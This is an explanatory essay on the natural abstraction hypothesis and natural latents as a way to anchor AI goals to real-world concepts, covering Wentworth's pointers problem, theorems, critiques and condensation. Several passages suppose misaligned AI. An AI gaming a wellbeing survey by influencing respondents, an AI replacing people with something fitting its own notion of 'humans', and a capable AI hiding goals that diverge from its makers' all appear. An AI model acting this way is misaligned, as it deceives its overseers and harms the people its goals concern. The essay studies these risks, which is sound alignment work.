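# Natural abstractions as shared anchors for pointing AI goals at real things

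## What it means to point a goal at something in the world

A natural abstraction is a concept that a wide variety of minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. "Tree", "temperature" and "gear" are candidates. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, and most of the work on it goes back to John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Alignment researchers care about natural abstractions because designers want an AI's goal to refer to things in the world, such as people actually being well. If a capable AI already has the same concept of the thing that people have, designers could attach the goal to that concept instead of describing the thing from scratch.

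Wanting people to be well is different from wanting reports that they are well. Suppose a city asks an AI to improve its residents' wellbeing and checks progress with a yearly survey. The residents' wellbeing is the referent, the thing in the world that the goal is about. The survey score is a signal, meaning a reading, label or report that stands for the referent but may not match it. A weak system that pursues the score will act much like one that pursues wellbeing, because helping people is its easiest way to raise the score. A stronger system can raise it in other ways, such as by influencing who answers the survey or how they understand the questions.

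The city could tell the AI to pursue the referent and treat the survey only as evidence about it. But that instruction has to identify the referent in terms a machine can use, which is hard even for ordinary things.

### Values and latent variables

People cannot directly observe wellbeing or most of the other things they care about. Eyes register light, ears register vibration, and from these a mind infers trees, cars and other people. Things that a mind includes in its model of the world but has to infer are called latent variables. Better reasoning cannot supply information that the observations lack. For example, no analysis of a video of a tree could determine the position of every atom in the tree.

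In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) represents a person as an idealised agent. The agent has a causal model of the world, made up of variables X linked by cause and effect, and a utility function u(X) that scores each state of those variables. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Most of the variables in X are latent (not directly observed), so the agent's values are mostly a function of latent variables. The model is also "lazy" in the programmer's sense, meaning that the agent works out a part of the world only when a decision calls for it. Utility can then depend on variables that the agent never works out, which is how someone can care about the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or think about.

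The agent cares about the true values of these variables. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, and a comforting lie would not fulfil that hope. Yet the variables belong to the person's own model. They are not the full physical state of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. So the inputs to human values seem to be both the real state of the world and high-level objects that exist only in a person's model of it.

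Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. From the inside, a latent variable feels like a pointer to something real. Solving the problem requires saying which things in the environment, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in the first mind's model, if any do, and defining "correspond" precisely enough to make it an objective for an AI. Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans, which has other problems.

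Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for a helpful AI to please. The AI could arguably ignore this value, since ghosts who do not exist cannot be unhappy. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) describes a case that is harder to dismiss, in which people base their morality on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors and justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. On learning the truth, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, abandon every rule that the ghosts supported and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, or try to work out which rules they would have come to anyway. An AI that knew them well could perhaps predict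 their reaction. But Demski argues that they would not trust their first reaction and would want to think it over carefully, so predicting it correctly would not settle what they value.

### The hidden atrocity

Pointing can also fail when the referent plainly exists. Wentworth describes an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in an obscure country. The AI does not yet know that this matters, so it has no reason to pick pictures that show it, and the person ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds happen to include mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. These rankings all fit the rule that the person dislikes mass graves in the news, and an AI that adopts this rule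 will prefer hidden killings to reported ones.

The AI in this story has learned the person's estimate of how good a world is, together with whatever distorts it. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures does not solve this. People cannot foresee all the effects of an action, their models of the world may be inaccurate, and some actions may not fit those models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern one. Learning from people's behaviour also falls short, because behaviour depends only on their estimates. It therefore cannot correct errors in those estimates, and it gives no information about how much people value things that their choices never affect. Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result that a preference for simple explanations does not fix this approach, because a learner with that preference can easily end up with exactly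 the wrong values, such as the right utility function with its sign reversed.

An approximation might be good enough if the AI were not optimising very hard. Demski assumes Goodhart's law, which he takes to mean that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimises for it.

An AI that wants to help therefore has two poor options. It can use the person's model of the world and inherit its mistakes, or it can use a better model of its own that lacks the variables the person's values depend on. In the second case, the AI and the person have different ontologies, meaning that they model the world in terms of different things and properties.

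Demski uses depression as an example. People commonly speak of it as one hidden condition behind many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. A single hidden variable may still be useful because it makes a model shorter or faster to run. An AI might track all the linked phenomena in detail but have no variable for depression, while the people it works for want depression gone and cannot hold the detailed picture in their heads. If the AI aims to convince them that depression is cured, it repeats the failure with the hidden genocide. If it uses their cruder model instead, it does the job badly.

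Wentworth thinks of the solution as translation between ontologies. Demski is not sure that a good translation always exists, and would not want an AI to use the best of several bad ones. He suggests instead requiring that the AI's estimates track the truth *as the people themselves judge it*, in the way that a layperson might trust an eminent psychiatrist's assessment of depression over their own. This requires less than a full translation, but the AI's model must still contain something that tracks what people care about.

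### Four claims in one hypothesis

Whether an AI's model will contain the thing a goal points at depends partly on the world. An alien with a radically different picture of the Earth could still notice the pattern that people call "tree", because examining one tree tells you something about the next. An abstraction is a short summary of part of the world that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposed that most physical systems have such summaries, that these are the concepts humans typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones, which together make up the natural abstraction hypothesis.

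Wentworth expects different minds to arrive at the same abstractions because only some information about a thing survives over a distance. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Noise wipes out the other details before they can affect anything far away. Chaos has the same effect in a box of gas. Every collision multiplies an observer's initial uncertainty, until only the conserved quantities (the total energy, the number of molecules, the volume of the box) are useful for prediction. Wentworth and David Lorell point out in *The Plan* (2025) that this holds for a superintelligence as much as for a human, because a superintelligence would also begin with some uncertainty about a real gas.

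Discussions of the hypothesis often treat separate claims as one. Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023) criticized this in *Natural Abstractions* and divided the hypothesis more finely than Wentworth had. Four claims matter for someone who wants to give an AI a goal.

The mildest claim is that good short summaries of the world exist. Lang and his co-authors regard some version of this as uncontentious, and the success of everyday physics and engineering supports it. If so, "tree" refers to a pattern that exists whether or not a given mind models it, and a goal about trees, unlike one about ghosts, can succeed or fail as a matter of fact.

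A further claim is that capable minds learn these summaries. According to Lang and colleagues, this would require most minds to draw on the same fairly small stock of information, and the concepts in that stock to be distinct, without shading into each other. One could define endless blends of a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, but the claim is that minds settle on speed and temperature and ignore the blends. General-purpose minds would also have to be able to learn concepts they do not yet have. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can pick it up from very few examples.

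If AI systems are like this too, researchers can hope to find a representation of "tree" inside a neural network, and people can convey what they mean without specifying it in full. Daniel Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) includes a rough calculation of how many examples a learner would need if it had no prior sense of what a word could mean. A million-bit picture can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A rule for telling apples from other things must give a yes or no for each form, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and a learner that favoured none of them at the start would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Babies learn "apple" from one or two, so they must start with a strong sense of what sort of thing a word could mean. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but much weaker evidence that machines share them, because humans also have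 a common brain design.

Minds may also agree for reasons that have less to do with the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, learners in similar conditions reach similar concepts, and the agreement may break when the conditions change. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, yet noise that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. A concept that works in ordinary use could fail in the same way once an AI optimises hard for it. A commenter on the post replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, affect nearly every learner. If so, this hypothesis is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Whether a concept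 is natural matters more for "good" than for "apple", and the same commenter guessed that the human concept of good is not natural.

Wentworth thinks that the things people care about are mostly natural abstractions. This is a separate claim from saying that the world has natural abstractions and that AI systems learn them. He told Filan that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. Designers who accept this can consider only goals about large-scale things, rather than every possible goal over quantum fields. He allows that some human words may not match natural abstractions, but thinks we would notice because people using such a word would keep confusing each other. He doesn't count the old classification of whales as fish as an example, because whales do sit at the edge of the cluster of fish.

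Human values are distinct from the objects they concern. "Person" and "pain" might be natural abstractions even if how people weigh one person's pain against another's is not. Lang and colleagues note that if human values themselves were natural abstractions that most AI systems learned, then even simple, hacky alignment schemes might work. If only the objects were natural abstractions, AI systems would still have simple internal representations of many human concepts, which would help researchers read them, but designers would have to specify more.

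Finally, designers must be able to attach a goal to the concept once an AI has it. The hypothesis does not guarantee this. A cardiologist and a poisoner can have the same concept of a healthy heart but different goals, and an AI might likewise understand what people mean by wellbeing and pursue something else. Wentworth and Lorell's preferred approach in *The Plan* is to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, look among them for a good target, and then redirect the AI's search process towards it. They describe this as a median plan among many, and they do not yet have the theory it needs.

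### What fails if concepts do not translate

Wentworth gave his fullest account of the stakes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued that an AI's thoughts are probably alien and would not translate well into human ones. Wentworth looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would give him Yudkowsky's overall outlook. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

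The argument assumes that people will build goal-directed AI systems far more powerful than themselves, so human interests will count only as far as those systems' goals include them. It then considers an extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Full value alignment would then be impossible, and so would reliable instruction-following, because the AI could not represent what the instructions mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would have its own alien notion of "humans", and would willingly replace people with something that fit that notion and used fewer resources. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, would produce loose correlations that fail in new situations. Corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to accept correction, would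 also be lost unless it happened to be a concept so natural that even a very alien mind could hold it. More capable systems would have even more alien ontologies, and a system clever enough to see that its goals must eventually diverge from its makers' would have a motive to hide them.

Wentworth calls this oversimplified. He expects that in such a world a translation exists but is long, and that designers would need very high precision to instil it. Longer translations require more precision because picking out one n-bit description means choosing correctly among 2^n possibilities, and each added bit doubles that number. If natural abstraction basically fails, he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. If it basically holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation, and all of these approaches become possible again.

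In June 2024, Wentworth gave "maybe about 10-20%" to Yudkowsky's being right on this point, based on his own reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme than that reconstruction. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected much larger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. He also guessed that more of the disagreement lay in a separate worry, that machine learning may be unable to point an AI reliably in any direction its builders choose, even when a short enough translation exists. Wentworth answered that he did not expect ordinary training to manage that either, and that his hopes rested mostly on other methods.

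Another commenter argued that an AI unable to understand what people want could not understand their physics books either, and would have to rebuild science through slow experiment. This is a fair objection to the idea of an AI with a wholly alien ontology. It is much weaker against an AI that has our concept of "electron" but not "dignity", and such an AI would still be dangerous.

Anyone who hopes to give an AI a goal by way of a shared concept has a series of questions to answer, and success on a later one does not make up for failure on an earlier one:

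1. Must two minds that predict the same part of the world well have the same concept of it? The mathematics of natural latents, variables that satisfy two conditions on how the parts of a system relate, was built to answer this.
2. Does the concept depend on the senses, scale or purposes of whoever is observing?
3. Which human concerns are about things that an AI is likely to have a concept of, and which depend on being human?
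4. Do separately trained AI models in fact arrive at the same concepts as one another?
5. Do those concepts match human ones, including in unusual cases?
6. Can designers attach a goal to such a concept inside a working model?
7. Does the goal stay on its target when the AI searches hard for ways to achieve it, or when its ontology shifts, as human ontology did when "water" became H2O?

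## Testing whether two minds must share a concept

Two minds can make exactly the same testable predictions about a part of the world and still have different concepts of it, because their models can have radically different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized this problem. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for the conditions under which a mind can be certain that its concept carries over to another mind's model, however strange that model is inside.

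In this thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be the states of two separate pieces of a gear. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about these observables, but each explains them with their own latent variable, or "latent". Alice wants to know whether Bob's latent determines hers, so that anyone who could read his could work out hers. Because she cannot see inside Bob's model, she wants this to hold for every latent he might be using.

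### Mediation and redundancy

Whether Alice can have her guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent L satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are statistically independent for anyone who knows L:

P[X₁, X₂ | L] = P[X₁ | L] · P[X₂ | L]

If you don't know how a die is weighted, a run of sixes changes what you expect next. Once you know the weighting exactly, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict another. The weighting satisfies mediation because it accounts for everything the rolls have in common.

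A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone is enough to determine it. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which you can tell from any one of many small patches of the picture.

Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory measures the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the larger of H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂), which are the average uncertainties about L that remain after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much X₁ still reveals about X₂ once L is known.

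A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. A mediator must include everything the observables share, but it can include more. For example, a die's weighting together with today's rainfall is still a mediator between rolls. A redundant variable can include only what is fully present in each observable, but it doesn't have to include all of that. Even a constant is redundant, because determining it takes no evidence.

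### The theorem and its converse

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator M between X₁ and X₂ determines any redundant variable R over them. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), they picture M as a pipe between the two observables. Information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so someone who inspects the pipe can read it there.

The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal R, so R is independent of itself. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value, since otherwise learning its value would tell you something new about it. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

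When the conditions hold approximately, so does the conclusion:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M. If this person also learns X₁, at most ε_red of that uncertainty remains, because X₁ nearly determines R. The rest is the information that X₁ gave them about R. This is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₁ gives someone who knows M at most ε_med bits about X₂, and X₂ determines R to within ε_red. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

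If Alice's latent is natural, her guarantee follows. Her latent is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator because it explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so his determines hers.

The converse is also true. Someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂, so X₁ is a mediator and Bob could use it as his latent. He could also use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. Alice can therefore guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two concepts differ only in how their values are labelled, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

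### A hidden bit, a biased coin and a gas

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once, hides the result, and reports it on a faulty display that shows the wrong side 10% of the time. Alice's latent is the hidden result, and X₁ and X₂ are two readings of the display with independent errors. Mediation holds exactly, since someone who knows the hidden result learns nothing from one reading about whether the other is wrong. Redundancy holds poorly, since one reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about a result that had only one bit to start with. By the theorem, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.938 bits of uncertainty about the hidden result. That is barely less than the original one bit, so the guarantee is nearly empty. Bob's latent could, for example, simply be the first reading, which is wrong about the hidden result 10% of the time.

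Now let each observable be a batch of readings instead of a single one:

| Readings in each observable | Doubt left by one observable (bits) | Most doubt that Bob's latent can leave (bits) | Chance that a majority vote of one batch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.9% |

With five readings in each batch, any latent that Bob could use to explain the relation between the batches almost settles the hidden result.

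Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with a biased coin. Carol does not know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two medians nearly always agree, except when the coin is close to fair. Given one batch, the uncertainty about the other batch's median averages 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Carol can estimate the bias from 1,000 tosses to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so the other median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty is roughly one bit for each, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

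The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem it determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The factor of 2 counts the redundancy error once for each batch. But Carol computed the median from the first batch, so that batch determines it perfectly, and counting the error only for the second batch halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

Carol's median is not a natural latent. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time will usually have the same median, so someone who knows only the median can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first. The bias is a better candidate if it is specified only to about the precision that a batch can reveal. Extra precision is harmful because someone who knows the exact proportion of heads in all the tosses can work out any one toss from the others, so the tosses are not independent given that proportion. Wentworth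 and Lorell warn in *Natural Latents: The Math* that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this problem.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example. When gas in a closed container has reached equilibrium, each of two well-separated chunks has enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Chaotic collisions have wiped out nearly everything else the chunks had in common, so temperature also mediates between them. Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature and explains the relation between the chunks by following the movement of all the gas in between. His explanation is a mediator, so anyone who has it can compute the temperature. A cruder concept, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C, is redundant, and temperature determines it. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this case informally and do not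 calculate the errors in bits.

Whether a latent is natural depends on the parts of the world being considered. If two gas-filled pistons press against each other, they settle at the same pressure but can have different temperatures. Pressure is then the natural latent between the pistons, while the natural latent within each one is pressure and temperature together.

### When natural latents exist

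X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent only if you can determine some quantity with certainty from either one alone, and the two variables are independent given that quantity. Two copies of the same newspaper, each with its own random smudges, come close to this. You can read the text from either copy, and once you know the text, you can't learn anything about one copy's smudges from the other's. A little noise is enough to break these conditions, so the interesting natural latents are nearly always approximate.

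Often not even an approximate latent of this kind exists. Two tosses of Carol's coin are related, since heads on one makes heads on the other more likely, but they agree only two-thirds of the time. Each toss would have to determine the latent by itself, and the only thing both tosses determine is a constant, which doesn't explain why they are related. The coin's bias does explain it, but one toss isn't enough to determine the bias.

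Grouping observables helps. If each of 1,000 rolls of a weighted die is a separate observable, no single roll reveals much about the weighting. Wentworth and Lorell have a weaker version of redundancy, which requires only that any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate, but the error bound they prove for it grows with the number of observables. If the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are another, each gives a good estimate of the weighting, and there are only two redundancy errors to add. Grouping doesn't exclude any latent that Bob could have used before, because a latent that makes all 1,000 rolls independent also makes the two halves independent.

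### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observables, and either assumption can fail. Even if both hold, Alice may get less than a designer needs.

She learns that Bob's latent determines hers, but his model may contain nothing that corresponds to hers. The Bob who tracks every bit of moving gas has enough information to determine the temperature, but he may never have computed it. A LessWrong review of *Natural Latents: The Math* gave a similar example. A learner with a lot of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The theorems would still apply, since the catalogue determines what is a tree, but the concept might not be stored in an easily accessible form. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication but worse for interpretability.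 It is also worse for attaching a goal, because designers would first have to find the function that turns the catalogue into "tree".

That function could also be impossible to use in practice. Lang and his co-authors made this objection to Wentworth's earlier theorems in 2023, and it applies equally here. Some cryptographic scrambling functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message determines the original, so the two are equivalent in information-theoretic terms, although nobody can read the scrambled one. People who hope an AI will share our concepts usually mean that translation will be fairly easy, and these theorems don't establish how hard it is.

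Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons, which they have not proved, to expect minds to represent natural latents directly. A system that predicts one observable from another, and can pass only a little information along the way, will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. A system that has to cope with the loss of any one input will tend to track information present in all of them. In both cases, that is the natural latent, if one exists.

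A natural latent can also be a fact about signals. Suppose the city that surveys its residents' wellbeing gets 20,000 replies and randomly splits them in half. The overall pattern of answers is an approximate natural latent between the halves, for the same reason as the die's weighting. An AI that models the replies well, and has a latent that explains why the halves resemble each other, will have the information that determines this pattern. But if residents generally overstate their wellbeing, both halves contain the overstatement, and so does the natural latent. The test can show that two minds share a concept of what the survey measures, but not that they share a concept of wellbeing. Using observables less prone to this distortion, such as medical records, would help, but each observable alone would leave more doubt about the latent, and the guarantee would weaken as it does with a single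 reading of the faulty display.

The mathematics also has a gap. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser form of redundancy, in which X₂ adds nothing to what X₁ reveals about the latent, and vice versa, though neither has to determine it. This lets a natural latent include irrelevant information. For 1,000 tosses of a coin, the coin's bias is a natural latent, and so is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on April 7, 2033. Two natural latents of this kind therefore need not determine each other. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by requiring each observable to determine the latent, but that might exclude some cases the looser form covers. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They have since added to their post introducing the paper that the proof had a fatal flaw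 and the problem is still open.

### Which natural latents a mind would learn

A dataset can have far more natural latents than any mind would use. Robert Adragna, who studied the assumptions behind the natural abstraction hypothesis in a fellowship run by the research group Dovetail, gives the example of a collection of dogs. "Dog" summarises what they all share, but any subset of them also shares something extra, such as three legs and grey fur, which gives another candidate latent. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets. Adragna asks which of these latents a sufficiently advanced AI would learn.

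We can narrow the list by applying the test to the properties of a single animal as well as to a group of animals. You can tell that something is a dog from its face, its bark or its genome, so "dog" is redundant over many properties. A bark doesn't reveal that a dog is grey and has three legs, so "grey three-legged dog" fails this second test, as do most arbitrary subsets. Breeds pass it, as do mammals and perhaps working dogs, so the list is still long, and the test doesn't settle which items on it a given mind will use.

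Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that a definition loose enough to include windows will admit a very large number of natural abstractions. He suspects that which ones a mind pays attention to will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. If he is right, the natural concepts used by two capable minds could have limited overlap. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one set of observables at a time.

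Neither version of redundancy works well for everyday objects. You can tell a gas's temperature from any chunk of it, but you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. A larger piece of the animal is often enough, and a scrap of DNA would be, but a precisely engineered machine might have no small part that shows what the whole machine is doing. This kind of information is in the arrangement of the parts. Requiring every part to determine the latent is therefore too strict, while requiring only that the latent can still be determined after losing any one part is too loose, because you can remove much more than one atom and still recognise a dog.

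Wentworth has accepted this point and suggested an intermediate condition, under which most random samples of, for example, 2% of the atoms would be enough. The simple version of this fails, because information can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts reveal it jointly while each part alone reveals nothing. The known ways of doing this need parts that each hold an enormous amount of information. Limiting how much each part can hold might therefore rescue the idea, but for now the theory fits temperature much better than it fits "dog".

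### Earlier theorems and their critics

Natural latents replaced two earlier lines of work, one of which was about information at a distance. In a chain of variables where each depends directly only on the one before it, such as the state of the air at increasing distances from a bell, the information that later variables give about the first can only shrink. It cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. The rest then passes along the chain almost without loss, so some quantity computed from one link nearly equals a quantity computed from the next. Over long enough distances, information is therefore either conserved or lost, a result Wentworth calls the telephone theorem.

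The other line of work extended a classical result in statistics, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. In Wentworth's generalised version, if many variables each interact directly with only a few others, and a short list of numbers summarises everything the variables reveal about some unknown parameters, then all but a limited number of the variables follow an "exponential family" distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution and is easy to calculate with. Wentworth hoped to prove that abstractions lead to such distributions, which would have made the abstractions much easier to compute. The proof he had in mind was wrong, and in 2023 he told Lang and his co-authors that he put an 80% chance on the statement itself being false. *Natural Latents: The Math* contains a related conjecture. The obvious proof fails because it needs every combination of values to have nonzero probability,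 while natural latents depend on some combinations being impossible or nearly so.

Lang, Chan and Jenner published the first complete proofs of both theorems about a year and a half after Wentworth had sketched them, and argued that he had relied on them too heavily. They pointed out that the telephone theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance, while the abstractions people use apply at moderate distances. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. They also objected to Wentworth's claim that it was basically proven that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries, because the theorems did not show that the summaries are small.

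Soares had questioned Wentworth at length about a related theorem and come to a harsher view. He found that it held only for an infinite number of variables, and he constructed a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. He objected that there are only finitely many windows, so he could conclude nothing about the concept "window" from the theorem. He thought that Wentworth had good intuitions and that someone could probably repair the theorem, but that Wentworth had oversold what his mathematics showed.

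Wentworth conceded much of this. He agreed that finite approximations were the right target, and admitted that he had underestimated how hard they would be and had been too excited when he made the claim about low-dimensional summaries. But he defended working informally, arguing that it is a mistake to make an idea precise before finding the right way to do so. Lang and his co-authors replied that somewhat more precision would get him to true results faster.

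Natural latents came out at the end of the same year and largely answer the objection about infinity, since the error bounds apply to two observables of any size. The 2025 paper also has complete proofs. The main remaining problems are the objection about how minds encode their concepts and the lack of experiments.

### The slow path to experiment

Wentworth began this work to test the hypothesis empirically. In April, September and December 2021, he sounded optimistic about starting experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major experiment, which Lang and his co-authors found worrying.

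The attempts he had made by then were small. He and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells turn on and off according to a simple fixed rule. These attempts basically did not work, though the game would have been a good first test because its rule is fully known and people readily see moving objects in the patterns. A calculation of "local" abstractions inside a network that generates images went quite well, and he also ran simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits. In his update at the end of 2022, he reported that theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice slower, which he noted can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality.

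Testing is difficult partly because finding what distant parts of a system have in common by brute force means considering an impossible number of combinations. *Natural Latents: The Math* conjectures that if any approximate natural latent exists, then redrawing every observable at random, each given the values of all the others, produces a copy of the system that is itself an approximate natural latent. A proof would give researchers a general recipe for constructing natural latents, but its usefulness would depend on the size of the error, which the conjecture does not specify.

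By the end of 2025, natural latents were no longer Wentworth and Lorell's main focus. In *The Plan* they call natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, and say they are looking for the next. Many gaps remain. Natural latents indicate which information has to pass between the parts of a system, but give little guidance on how a mind would represent it. They may indicate which variables belong in a law, such as the one relating a gas's pressure to its temperature, but not what the law is. There is also no good method for generating a realistic sample of the low-level details from a high-level description.

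Wentworth and Lorell see two ways forward. One is to keep studying physical systems for properties that favour particular abstractions, the approach that led to natural latents. The other is to train different networks on data from the physical world and look for regularities in how they represent it, so that researchers could learn about abstractions by looking inside the networks. They understand the second approach less well, and it was still very much an open problem going into 2026.

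Some readers of *The Plan* doubted that these early results would lead further. One accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a fully general theory, and of treating very different things as one, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". Another thought the work clarified some extremely simple cases, and that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. The worked cases are simple, as the second reader said. The hidden bit, the coin and the gas each have a definite quantity behind the observations, and it is easy to say what the observables are.

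### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, published in 2025, is a rival theory with similar aims. In his review, *Condensation*, Abram Demski says that Claude Shannon's information theory is about encoding information when you have to encode all of it, while condensation is about organising information so that you can answer questions without going through everything. In a follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski explains that the name distinguishes it from compression, which also saves space but mashes information together instead of sorting it into separate droplets.

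Suppose you need to store the answers to three questions, and each answer consists of one bit common to all three and one bit of its own. If you compress everything into one notebook, you store only four bits but have to unpack all four to answer any question. If you keep a notebook for each question, you read only two bits at a time but store six, because the common bit appears three times. The best arrangement is to give the common bit and each private bit their own notebooks, so that you store four bits and read two. The common bit is the natural latent over the three answers, since each answer reveals it and the answers are independent once you know it.

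*Elementary Condensation* summarises Eisenstat's main result as saying that a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on it. Condensation handles Adragna's question better than natural latents do because it compares whole arrangements of concepts, so a separate notebook for grey three-legged dogs belongs only if it makes the arrangement more efficient. But the agreement is again conditional, because it applies only to agents whose arrangements are close to ideal, and some data may not allow one. The agents must also start from the same set of questions, and an AI's questions about people may not be the ones that people would ask.

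## Checking whether the concept depends on who is observing

The natural latents theorem applies to two minds that already make the same predictions about the same observables. Real minds differ in what they can sense, how much they can compute and what they want, and any of these differences could change the concepts they form. If an AI shares the concept "tree" with people mainly because it resembles them in these ways, then new sensors or far more computing power could cause its concept to stop matching theirs.

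*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike, and hardly at all because of how the world is structured. It challenges anyone who disagrees to name an abstraction, claiming that it should be possible to design a system that lacks that abstraction by changing the system's senses, environment, computing power or goals.

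### Four ways observers can differ

Suppose two systems with the same goals explore the same place through cameras that are identical except that one records colour and the other only black and white. The system with the colour camera will probably form the concept "blue", and the other probably won't. Few people would conclude that colour is not a natural abstraction, since the cameras explain the difference. But the natural abstraction hypothesis then depends on an unstated assumption that both minds receive roughly the same information.

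The natural abstraction hypothesis also assumes that observers live in similar environments. The people of North Sentinel Island, who have almost no contact with the outside world, probably have no concept of a laptop. That would count against the hypothesis only if one of them moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still didn't form the concept.

The concepts an observer forms also depend on its memory and computing power. In the post's example, a tarantula would not learn what Bulgaria is from lectures on Bulgarian history, because its nervous system cannot hold the concept. A mind that could model every detail of the world would not need abstractions, which are useful because they save effort.

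Observers with different goals are the hardest case for the hypothesis. Mice presumably recognise the vibrations of a cat coming up behind them, and honeybees recognise the dance that signals flowers about 40 metres away. People don't pick up either concept in ordinary life. A defender could answer that people can learn what the dance means from a description, but the post replies that only people who set out to understand bees learn it, and that it took researchers years. If the hypothesis is only that a mind can learn another mind's concepts when it tries to, then "converge" is a misleading word for it.

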